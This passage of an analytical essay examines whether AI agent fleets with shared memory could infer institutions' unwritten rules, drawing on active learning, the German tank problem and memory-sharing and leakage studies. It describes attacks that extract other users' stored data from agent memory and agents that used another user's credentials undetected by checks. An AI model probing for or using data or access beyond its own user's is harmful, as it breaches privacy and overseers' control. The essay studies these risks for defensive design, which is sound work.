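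Mixing institutions has a similar effect. Suppose the 12,000 claims went to fifty insurers whose limits range from $2,000 to $8,000, and the records lack labels linking each claim to its insurer. The share of approved claims then falls gradually from all to none between those amounts, so no individual limit is visible. With labels, each insurer has 240 claims and an expected gap of $83, which is useful but much wider than $1.67. A rule with more conditions divides the records in the same way. If one insurer sets a separate limit for each of 20 procedures, the fleet has 600 claims per procedure and an expected gap of $33, while a single clinic averages less than one claim per procedure.

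### Tests that an instance can choose

So far, the patients' treatment has determined the size of every claim. Suppose instead that one instance could choose the sizes. It first files a claim for $5,000, halfway up the range. The insurer approves it, so the limit is at least $5,000, and the next claim is for $7,500. The insurer refuses that one, so the instance tries $6,250. Each answer halves the range that remains, and after n claims its width is:

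L/2ⁿ

By choosing the size of each claim, one instance can narrow the limit to a range of $2.44 (10,000/4,096) with twelve claims and no pooling. An instance that could only watch claims of random size would need 8,191 of them to expect a range that narrow, which would take one clinic almost 700 years. With a thirteenth chosen claim, the first instance would know the limit more precisely than the fleet does after a year of passive observation.

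Researchers call this *active learning*. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* compares random and chosen examples for learning a simple threshold. To classify all but a fraction ε of new cases correctly, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε, but a number of chosen ones proportional only to log(1/ε). The learner can choose from cases it already has. *Activized Learning* describes a method for thresholds in which the answers to log₂(m) + 1 chosen cases give as much information as the answers to all m. An instance with 2,048 claims waiting could therefore learn as much about the limit by filing 12 of them as by filing them all.

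Halving is fragile when answers are unreliable. If the insurer decides one claim in ten wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 12 is 72%, and after a wrong answer the search never leaves the wrong half. The usual remedy is to repeat each test. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) sets out a procedure that stays at each midpoint until the share of positive answers is clearly above or below one half. Filing each of the insurer's claims five times and going with the majority would reduce the chance of an error in the search to about 10%, but would take 60 claims. The number of tests still grows slowly with the desired precision if the approval rate drops sharply at the limit, but it can grow much faster if the rate falls gradually. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, observes that most theoretical guarantees for active learning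 rely on restrictive low-noise assumptions and simple classes of model.

Dasgupta shows that choosing the tests may not help at all when the cases to find form a narrow interval. Suppose the insurer refuses only claims between $6,200 and $6,300. An approved claim outside that band rules out only the sizes close to it. With a hundred possible bands of $100 each, an instance needs about 50 tests for an even chance of hitting the right one. About 120 of the fleet's 12,000 ordinary claims would fall in the band without any planning. Choosing claim sizes doesn't help with the request rate or the random audits either, because in those examples the insurer's behaviour doesn't depend on the size of the claim.

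An instance cut off from all the others can still use this search to find a hidden limit if it can choose what it submits. Filing invented claims would be fraud, but an insurer may offer a legitimate way to ask, such as an online form that tells a clinic whether a treatment at a given price needs advance approval. An instance with unlimited use of that form could find the limit in a few seconds. Delayed answers slow the search because each test depends on the result of the one before. If each answer takes nine days, 12 tests take 108 days. A coordinated fleet would finish much sooner, because 999 instances could test every multiple of $10 below $10,000 on the same day, and a second round would narrow the limit to one cent.

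### The serial numbers on German tanks

Outsiders can rarely check an inference of this kind about a real organisation, because its records are private. After Germany's defeat in the Second World War, the records of its armaments ministry became available, and Ruggles and Brodie (1947) compared them with wartime Allied estimates in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London had begun to analyse the markings on captured German equipment, which German makers used to trace defects and manage spare parts. A single serial number reveals little about an arms industry, but the division gathered about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books and repair records.

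Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the estimate for the simplest case, in which a maker numbers its tanks from 1 to N and the Allies see k of the numbers at random, the highest of them m. There are C(N, k) equally likely sets of k numbers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In C(m − 1, k − 1) of those sets, the highest number is m. Averaging over all possible values of m shows that the highest number should be k(N + 1)/(k + 1) on average. Putting the observed m in place of that average and solving for N gives the estimate:

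N̂ = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The formula in effect adds the average gap between the observed serial numbers to the highest one. The highest serial number is like the largest approved claim in the insurer example, but there is no equivalent of the smallest refused claim, so the formula has to extrapolate.

Ruggles and Brodie describe the reasoning but don't give the formula. In their example, a company made rubber tyres for tank wheels in numbered moulds. Analysts had about 20 mould numbers, the highest of which was 77. The average gap between numbers was about 3, so they estimated that there were about 80 moulds, close to the 79.85 that the formula gives.

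For monthly tank production, Ruggles and Brodie set the serial-number estimates beside the figures that American and British intelligence agencies had agreed on in August 1942, and beside the German records:

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
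| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were 39% too high for the first month, 10% too low for the second and 4% too low for the third. The intelligence agencies estimated production at four to eight times its actual level.

The analysts had to do a lot of work before they could use this arithmetic. Each type of tank had its own series, the authorities gave makers separate bands of numbers, and each new model started on a fresh block of 100, which left gaps. The analysts estimated the gaps from the last two digits. For one type, 42% of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, which suggested that many blocks were only partly used. From 1940 the makers also replaced their names with three-letter codes. The analysts still identified many of them by the style of their nameplates or by inspectors' stamps, which hadn't changed. Krupp's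 factory at Magdeburg, for example, had filed its name off the old plate and stamped the code on it.

A handful of vehicles could be enough if each had enough markings. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of the new Panther tank, but they had only two to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Analysts used the mould numbers on the tyres to estimate how many moulds the tyre makers had, asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and allowed for replacements. They estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. To reach this estimate, they needed the British manufacturers' knowledge of how such factories work as well as the markings.

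Capturing more numbers of the same kind would not have prevented the failures. The estimates for assault guns, which Germany mounted on tank chassis, were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, mainly because the field teams had neglected to record the guns' markings. One collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The first estimate for the V-2 rocket missed many experimental rockets because they carried numbers from a different series. In the largest overestimate, the analysts put production of the V-1 flying bomb in June and July 1944 at 18,000, when it was probably no more than 6,000. They had counted components, which were being made at that rate, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up the assembly of finished bombs.

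## What AI systems have been shown to learn from pooled experience

Human analysts worked out how many tanks Germany was building, but published experiments only partly answer whether a fleet of language models would work out an insurer's limit from its own records. Several show that agents complete more tasks when they can use one another's experience, and a few show that a model can infer a fact that no single record contains. Neither result establishes that a fleet learns how a particular institution works. Agents can pass on useful tips without learning how the organisation works, and a model that can identify a city from a list of distances may still miss a review limit in a year of untidy claims.

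### Agents that use one another's lessons

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory system for settings in which every user has their own agent. Each agent keeps two kinds of notes. Preferences record what its user wants, such as a naming convention for code, and stay with that user. Experiences record how to carry out a kind of task and which preferences to look up while doing it. After a task, a language model compares the new record with up to five similar experiences from the same user and adds, replaces or removes entries. A model then merges the accepted changes into a common pool. When an agent starts a new task, it receives up to five experiences from its own notes and the common pool combined, and fills in the details from its user's preferences.

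The researchers tested ShareMem on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded pages of real websites, and divided the tasks among 20 simulated users. A step counted as successful if the agent chose both the right page element and the right action. The four models tested got 32% to 38% of steps right without memory, and 41% to 45% with notes from their own user's history. Adding the common pool to these notes raised the success rate by another 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model.

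The setup of this comparison favoured sharing, because the researchers gave all the example tasks for a website to one user and all the test tasks to another. An agent with only its own user's notes therefore had no experience of the test site, while the common pool contained notes on it. When the researchers redistributed the tasks so that users already had experience of the same site in about half of the cases, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When users had such experience in almost every case, the gain was −0.13 points, effectively zero.

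If the pool had revealed patterns that no user could see alone, sharing should still have helped at that stage, because the pool had many more examples than any one user. On this benchmark, sharing seems to have helped by filling gaps in what each user had tried. Websites may have few patterns that only pooling can reveal, since a button usually does the same thing for everyone. A clinic that has just started dealing with an insurer is in the same position as the users who had never visited the test site.

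ShareMem's gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, at 1.3 to 2.5 points of average success on delivery, shopping and travel tasks and 0.2 to 2.9 points on a coding test. The quality of the records also mattered. The Mind2Web examples were demonstrations by people. When the researchers replaced them with agents' own attempts, which are closer to what a deployed fleet would collect, ShareMem's step success fell by 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the version without sharing. The difference between these losses is larger than any gain from sharing on Mind2Web.

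Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues at the storage maker Kioxia measured how much time agents save by sharing experience (*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, 2026). Ten agents each answered 50 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article. The agents shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them, and their success rate reached 62%. A single agent with the same kind of memory needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. This agrees with Drexler's arithmetic for pooled experience.

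The single agent appears to have answered the same 50 questions ten times, following the order in which the ten agents had worked. It then had as much experience as the ten agents combined, and it achieved the same result. Pooling made the learning ten times faster, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the ten agents learned something a single agent could not. Since every question came up ten times, a later agent may also have been able to look up how an earlier one had answered it.

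Kim, He and colleagues (2026) tested sharing experience among 34 language models in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*. They cut successful attempts at a task into chunks of up to five steps and stored each chunk with a description of the situation in which it began. Agents could then search for chunks from similar situations, receiving one at a time. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, the success rate rose from 47% without the store to 55% with it. It reached 64% after the researchers trained a ranking model to pick the chunks most likely to help. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the rate rose from 18% to 20%, or two more tasks out of 88.

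Records from weaker and stronger models both helped. On ALFWorld, success rose steadily as the researchers enlarged the store from 10% to 100% of its full size. On WebArena, success dipped at 50% and then recovered. But the baseline agent had no memory, so these figures combine the benefit of having a memory with the benefit of sharing it.

Kim and colleagues also kept only successful attempts and left the use of failures to later work. A claims system built this way would discard refused claims, so it would have to estimate the insurer's limit by extrapolating from the largest approved claim, much as the Allied analysts extrapolated from the highest serial number.

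### Learning from a bank's verdicts

Of these experiments, the one in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) is the most like filing claims. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company and tested its memory product, Spark. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents could search about 700 policy documents containing the bank's rules. Each agent attempted every task four times, starting with an empty memory, and wrote lessons into the memory after each attempt.

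The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, which is about as much as an insurer's approval or refusal reveals. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the success rates, including those from a further test where each model used a finished memory built by the other.

| What the agent could use besides the documents | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
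|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Lessons from verdicts alone | 10.3% | not tested |
| Lessons from verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large improved over repeated attempts only when it had memory. On the first attempt, it solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. By the fourth, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. The researchers ran each condition once, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

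The agents attempted the same tasks more than once, so they might simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue against this, because the lessons are rules about situations, the simulated customer talks differently each time, and a different model can use the same rules. But lessons from one task seem to have helped little with others. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, the memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet agents succeeded on first attempts no more often than they did without memory. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own decisive rule. The agents built up rules for many separate situations, but there is no sign that they formed a general picture of the bank from these rules.

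### Reading five records and counting thousands

The design of these memories also limits what agents can learn from them. ShareMem gives an agent five entries and the store for ALFWorld gives it one chunk, however large the pool is. Suppose an instance uses five of the fleet's 12,000 claims to estimate how often the insurer asks for an extra document. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which is worse than the 8.7 points a clinic would get from its own 12 claims. To benefit from the whole pool, the fleet needs a distillation job, a piece of code or some other way to count the records.

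A hidden limit is easier to use. If the search returned the five past claims closest in size to the new one, they would nearly always show whether the insurer will approve it. The instance would then behave as if it knew the limit, although nobody had stated it. This only works if the search sorts claims by amount, which a search by similarity of wording may not do.

Yamanaka and colleagues ran a small experiment on the same problem. A simulated player chose repeatedly among three slot machines with different chances and sizes of reward. One strategy stayed with a machine after a win and left it after a loss, which is how an agent behaves if it copies its most relevant memory. Another strategy kept an average for each machine, usually chose the machine with the highest average, and earned much more. The researchers observed that most tests of language-model agents use environments in which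 the same action always has the same result, so these tests give little reason to build memories that average over many records.

### Facts that no single record contains

A model can also combine records during training. Research on this starts with *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a paper by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Toronto, Anthropic and elsewhere. They were interested in whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact from hints left in other documents after a developer had censored every statement of that fact from its training data.

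The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, further training the finished models on new examples. In one task, the examples gave distances and directions between known cities and an unidentified city labelled, for example, "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No example identified City 50337. The researchers then asked the model which city it was, which country it was in and what people ate there, without showing the examples again. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time.

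The paper calls this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. It is inductive because the model generalises from many examples, and out-of-context because none of the examples is in front of the model when it answers. The researchers tested it with five tasks:

| Task | One training record | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from an unknown city to a known one | Which city it is | GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time |
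| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's chance of heads | Models separated coins of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and 8 of 8 GPT-4 runs |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's definition | GPT-3.5 defined most simple functions and struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Better than the baseline, but poor |
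| Parity Learning | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers usually checked how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different city, coin or function. With 19 functions, a model that guessed only among the valid definitions would score about 5%.

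The Coins task most closely resembles the insurer's habit of asking for extra documents on a share of claims. Telling a chance of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined a large number of records. Their direct answers were often wrong, but the researchers could still tell the two groups apart because models trained on the 0.8 coin consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 0.7 coin did.

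The model did poorly on Mixture of Functions, where the records had no name to which it could attach what it learned. Pooled claims without the insurer's name are much like those records, so the result matters for them too. The missing name may not explain the whole difference in results, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Results varied between runs and with the wording of the question. The researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because those cases require much more complex inferences. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

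The amount of data was realistic for a fleet. Each unknown city had 5,045 examples, less than half the number of claims the thousand clinics file in a year. But every example in the dataset was included to reveal the same kind of hidden fact, whereas a fleet's logs would mix claims with appointment reminders, error messages and much else, and might describe fifty insurers.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without further training, and the model essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. However, they didn't let it reason step by step. A distillation job that reads a batch of transcripts can use a newer model that reasons at length about them, and the 2024 experiment provides little evidence about how well that would work.

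Later research has had mixed results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to consistently make one kind of choice, such as taking the risky option. In some circumstances, the models could then describe themselves as risky. This suggests that a model can sometimes describe a habit it learned only from examples.

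*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could recognise behaviour it knew only from a description. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always replied in German, one answered only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and one used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the models sample replies and asked which chatbot had produced them. GPT-4o could identify the German-speaking one, but the models otherwise struggled to give the right name, although they were better at describing the behaviour. GPT-4o became less likely to name the vowel chatbot after seeing its replies.

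In the insurer example, this would be like reading that some insurers review large claims by hand, then recognising the practice from a series of delays. A brief search found no repeat of the five original tasks on models released in 2026.

### The unwritten rules of an organisation

A direct test would give agents only the results of their work for many customers and check whether they can infer a rule that an organisation has never written down. Several projects come close, but a short search of the research literature found no such test. The search was not thorough enough to show that none exists.

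*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google Cloud, comes closest to showing that an AI system can learn about an institution from experience. Its agent starts with an organisation's written policy, in which the researchers deliberately put gaps and ambiguities, so an agent that follows the text faithfully will do the wrong thing in those places. Ordinary memory systems almost never succeeded in these cases, because they treated the written policy as correct and reinforced the mistake. PolicyBank revises its reading of the policy after corrective feedback in tests before deployment. It closed up to 82% of the performance gap between the agent and a human reference.

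Choi and colleagues show that an agent can learn what an organisation really requires when its written rules are misleading. But the agent started with the organisation's policy and received corrections, which insurers seldom give when they refuse a claim. Also, nothing indicates that the feedback came from many customers.

Other projects supply the knowledge differently. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) tests whether agents follow 11 purchasing rules, including approval thresholds, which they read in company documents. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent learns undocumented facts by questioning simulated employees. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) introduces a workplace benchmark, Trainee-Bench, with hidden information and similar tasks on successive days. That setting would suit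 a test of unwritten rules, but the benchmark measures exploration, scheduling and learning in general.

Older software that predicts insurers' decisions is more relevant to what AI can infer about institutions, though it has less in common with language models. Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Claim*, trained a neural network on 2,905,026 claims from two American health systems to predict how several insurers would respond. With the threshold set so that 95% of its predicted denials were correct, the network found 22% more of the actual denials in one health system than the best alternative did. It could only do this if it had picked up regularities in how insurers decide. However, it returns a prediction for each claim, and nobody can read a list of rules from it.

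A newer system puts such predictions into words. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) includes a sample report on a claim of $8,909 to an insurer called Harvest Grove, which denies 26.4% of its claims, compared with an industry average of 27.4%. The report puts the chance of denial at 79.8% and lists three main reasons: the claim has taken 55 days to process, the amount is high, and the clinic filed it in June. The data may not describe a real company, but a pooled view of a named insurer could look like this. However, a long delay may be a by-product of the review that leads to a denial, in which case it would not reveal the insurer's rule. A system can predict denials well and still misunderstand why the insurer denies claims.

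Together, the experiments make it plausible that a fleet could learn an institution's simpler rules. Tablan and colleagues obtained usable lessons from single-bit verdicts, and the Coins task shows that training can combine more than a hundred noisy records into an estimate. A current model would very likely find a fixed $5,000 limit if asked to analyse a table of 12,000 labelled claims. It is less certain that a deployed memory system would give a model the records in that form, or that the model would look for a limit without being asked. Rules with many conditions, and rare events such as audits, are further from what these experiments tested.

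The missing test would not be hard to build. Researchers could simulate an insurer with a hidden limit, a rate of document requests and occasional audits, and have a thousand instances file claims for different clinics. They could then ask instances with and without a shared memory to state the rules and predict decisions on new claims. Adding a single instance with 12,000 claims of its own would help separate the effect of pooling from the effect of having more records.

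### Learning in weights and learning in a readable store

An operator can find out what its fleet has learned about an insurer by reading a shared store. The lessons in the banking experiment are short rules that pair a situation with the action to take. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank of lessons that keeps references to each lesson's sources. It raised average scores on eleven benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.9 points over agents without memory. In *FederatedSkill* (2026), users' agents share proposed changes to a library of skills instead of their raw records, and a user can review each change.

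Nobody can read a lesson in the weights, and an operator could read every training record and every output and still miss it. *Connecting the Dots* reports that its models learned facts that appear nowhere in the training data, and that a model can use such a fact without stating it. Questioning the model helps only partly. GPT-3.5 predicted distances from the unknown cities to far-off ones with an average error of 283 kilometres, but when asked for the city's name it was wrong 44% of the time.

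A store is also easier to correct. If the insurer raises its limit to $6,000, someone can edit one line, and every instance that retrieves it will use the new figure. To change the weights, the operator has to retrain the model. Tablan and colleagues say this requires computing infrastructure and a new round of safety evaluation, and risks the model losing other skills. Cursor's updates every few hours show that some companies can retrain often, but such training adjusts general behaviour and offers no direct way to replace one fact.

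A memory store can be written in readable text and still be too large for anyone to inspect in practice. The ALFWorld store that Kim and colleagues built contains 86,833 chunks of recorded actions. Consolidation can make a store short enough for a person to check. In three coding tests with ShareMem, adding new lessons to the common pool without consolidating them left 462 to 493 entries, while the two-step method left between 1 and 40 and led to better code. But during consolidation a model also compares several users' lessons and draws general conclusions from them, so the shorter store may contain more institutional knowledge than the records it replaced.

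Deletion is difficult in both cases. In ShareMem, if an agent removes a lesson from its user's notes, the copy in the common pool may remain. Spark merges contributions that repeat each other and derives new lessons from groups of related ones, without human review. If a clinic left the service and asked for its data back, the operator could delete the clinic's records but might not know which derived lessons depended on them.

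Deleting a lesson may not remove the knowledge either. If the operator erases the line about the $5,000 limit but keeps the 12,000 claims from which a model derived it, the next distillation job can derive it again. *Connecting the Dots* started from the same problem with training data. In either case, the operator would have to find and remove the evidence as well as the conclusion.

How much evidence remains depends on what the store keeps. Yamanaka and colleagues argue that agents should save their raw experience, because a summary written for one task leaves out details that another may need. They gave an agent questions about a company's internal regulations and allowed it 100 document lookups. An agent that saved whole documents used up its lookups more slowly and could answer more questions than one that saved only what the current question required. This is a drawback for an operator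 who wants to keep a claims system narrow, because a raw archive can be used to answer questions about an insurer that nobody anticipated when the records were saved.

A memory store built by one model can also help another. Mistral Large, using the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, succeeded more often at the banking tasks than Sonnet did without memory. Replacing the model therefore doesn't remove what the fleet has learned, and anyone who copies the store can use it with a different system.

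## Leakage between users, and what stopping it leaves in place

When a thousand clinics share one memory store, one clinic's records could turn up in another's session. *Cross-user leakage* occurs when a system discloses to one user information that another user supplied. Researchers have measured it in several ways and tested defences against it. Some of these defences barely affect the fleet's ability to learn about insurers.

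A leak repeats information that a user put in. If the instance at clinic B mentions that the insurer refused clinic A's $5,200 claim in March, someone can find the line in the store where clinic A's instance recorded it. Such a leak may breach a patient's privacy and reveal almost nothing about the insurer. Aggregation produces information that no clinic recorded, such as the fact that the insurer reviews claims above $5,000. An instance can state that limit without mentioning any clinic or claim.

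### The research group's playbook

Some cases are harder to classify. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent writes her preferred methods and parameters, which may hint at her unpublished work, into a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the direction of her research.

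Bhattarai and Vu call this a leak, and it is one if the summary repeats her parameters. But the summary might say only that the group seems to be turning to a new family of proteins. She never wrote that down, so searching the playbook for that sentence would find nothing. The agent inferred it from her settings, much as a fleet infers a limit from claims.

If the crystallographer's entries were deleted, the agent would have no basis for its remark, so the secret is hers and a defence that protects her records could protect it. The insurer's limit would remain just as visible if any one clinic's claims were deleted, because the other 999 clinics' claims also show it. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, is also based on comparing results with and without that person's data. The playbook could also reveal a pattern like the insurer's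 limit. If six members had each moved to similar methods, the summary would reveal the laboratory's direction, and no member could prevent that by withdrawing her own entries.

### How one user's information reaches another

The simplest cause of leakage is a search that ignores who is asking (a read function R that does not use u′). MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, examined this in memory systems that serve many customers. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers created synthetic users and traced the disclosures to pooled retrieval, which returned one user's entries to another.

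Information can also leak through a summary. When a model condenses fifty records into one paragraph, the paragraph often doesn't show who each sentence came from, so a later check can't compare the source with the reader's identity. In other cases, an instance applies one user's convention to someone who never asked for it, as with the two meanings of "last year" in the hospital database.

Retrieving someone else's record doesn't always cause harm. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents whose shared memory contains several users' login credentials, and distinguishes between exposing a credential, using it, and changing the other user's account. Agents used another person's credential mainly when memory held none for the current user and only one from someone else, worded as if it belonged to the current user. When the current user's own credential was also there, misuse nearly disappeared.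 The official success check missed some of the harm, passing 29 runs that used another user's access token. A claims fleet with the same fault might get every detail of a claim right but file it through another clinic's account with the insurer.

This leakage can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can make it worse. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone limited to ordinary text queries could make an agent reveal stored interactions with other users. They developed an automated extraction method for attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the agent and showed that it worked on two representative agents. A later attack, ADAM, adapts its queries to the agent's earlier responses. Lin and colleagues point out that ADAM's success rate measures how often an attempt recovers at least one new record, not how much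 of the memory an attacker obtains. For the clinics, the leak of a single patient's file would be serious, but someone trying to find the insurer's limit this way would need many records or one distilled rule.

### Leaks among colleagues

Colleagues who share an agent are entitled to some of one another's information, so a test for leakage has to specify who may know what. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 synthetic workplace scenarios in fields such as healthcare, aviation and public administration. Each fact has two labels, one for whether the agent should use it for the task and one for which users may have access to it. An agent scheduling a meeting, for example, needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven but should not reveal that she has a medical appointment. Every task can be completed without revealing anything inappropriate.

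The researchers tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, under a strong instruction to protect privacy. In one design, a single agent held everyone's information. In two others, each user had an agent that knew only that user's information and had to ask the other agents for the rest, either directly or through a coordinator. The researchers counted a fact as disclosed if it surfaced in any of three runs, so the rates are higher than those for a single run.

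The single agent used an average of 37% of the facts it should have left out. This fell to 26% when separate agents worked with a coordinator and 19% when they contacted one another directly. In these divided systems, between 10% and 34% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a colleague reached that colleague's agent, depending on the model and design. Divided agents also gathered fewer of the necessary facts. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 99% as a single agent and 68% when separate agents talked directly. With every model and design, agents either disclosed something improperly or missed a necessary fact in at least 80% of runs.

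These rates come from invented workplaces, and human annotators agreed with the labels on who may have access in only 81% of cases, so some apparent violations are debatable. The pattern of errors is more informative. In the single-agent design, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 0.2% of personal facts with no bearing on the task, but 36% of private details attached to useful facts and 43% of facts that only seemed relevant to the decision. An insurer's habits are usually relevant to a claim, so these results suggest that a model left to judge what is too sensitive to share will tend to disclose them.

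### Ordinary requests that change someone else's answer

Yang and colleagues measured how often one user's convention spoils another user's result. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them. In one, a hospital user asks for the most common procedures and adds that, for a utilisation review, repeats of a procedure on the same patient count only once. In another, a member of a Slack workspace agrees with the agent that messages containing links are usually automated and shouldn't count as activity.

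The researchers paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times. They used two hospital-record databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and a simulated Slack workspace. The earlier convention changed the later user's result in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which a user could easily accept. The agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures on MIMIC-III.

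Users of a deployed system should not expect more than half of their answers to be wrong. The hospital agent's memory held only five records, and the agent retrieved four of them for each question. The researchers also worded the later questions so that it would probably find the misleading record. The rates therefore show how readily an agent applies a convention it has retrieved. In a store with a million records, retrieval would often miss the misleading one.

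In a claims fleet, it matters whether a stored record reflects one clinic's convention or a fact about the insurer. Suppose clinic A tells its instance to split long treatments into separate claims because its accountant prefers it. If clinic B's instance copies this, it has made the mistake that Yang and colleagues studied. But if the insurer pays split claims faster, clinic B's instance has learned something useful about the insurer. The stored record could look the same in both cases. Comparing records from many clinics is one way to tell which is true, so the information used to correct these mistakes also reveals how the insurer works.

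### Separate stores and ownership filters

An operator can give each clinic its own store. Partitioning memory this way blocked the leak in the MemLeak experiments, and so did two less drastic measures. One filtered a shared store by each entry's recorded owner, and the other checked the owner of each search result before the agent could use it.

Separate stores also limit what an instance can learn about the insurer from memory. With only its own clinic's 12 claims, the instance again has an expected gap of $1,538 around the review limit. This holds only while no distillation job or training run combines the clinics' records, so fully isolating the instances would require preventing that too.

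Many operators will want a common store alongside the private ones, because otherwise the clinics gain nothing from each other's experience. Gupta and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving each agent a private memory and access to a shared one. With memory, the agents gathered a larger share of the facts they needed, by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of facts exposed to the wrong colleague also rose, from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents sent each other fewer inappropriate facts in messages, but many facts reached the wrong people through memory instead.

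Ownership filters can fail through ordinary programming mistakes. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them had helped build. MemClaw kept different customers' records apart throughout the test. However, an agent that requested a record by its identifier could receive one meant for another agent of the same customer, because MemClaw checked only which customer was making that kind of request. The operator fixed the fault during the study. A billing company that kept all its clinics in one customer account would have needed the missing check to keep one clinic's agent from receiving another clinic's records.

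Even a filter that never fails protects only information that has an owner, and here the owner is the user whose work produced the record. The insurer is only observed, so it owns no entries. A rule derived from 400 clinics' refusals has no obvious single owner either, and an operator will probably file it as common knowledge, which the filter lets every clinic read. Lin and colleagues formally require that retrieval give a user only entries they have permission to see. That requirement covers stored entries before a model combines them, and their survey adds that derived summaries need a separate check of all their sources.

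### Access rules that follow the information

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a stricter rule for an assistant that talks to many people on behalf of one owner. Each stored item m has an audience Aud(m), the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the assistant may use the item only when:

V ⊆ Aud(m)

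Everyone now present must therefore have been in the original audience. The software applies this rule before the model receives the prompt, so secrecy doesn't depend on the model's behavior. If the software can't establish who is present, it supplies only public information. In a test with 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly checks that the software implements the rule correctly.

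Applied to the claims fleet, with the billing company as owner, a record from clinic A has the audience {company, A}. When an instance works for clinic B, the current viewers are {company, B}, and the rule excludes the record. A lesson drawn from both clinics' records needs an audience of its own. The safe choice is the people who may see every source:

{company, A} ∩ {company, B} = {company}

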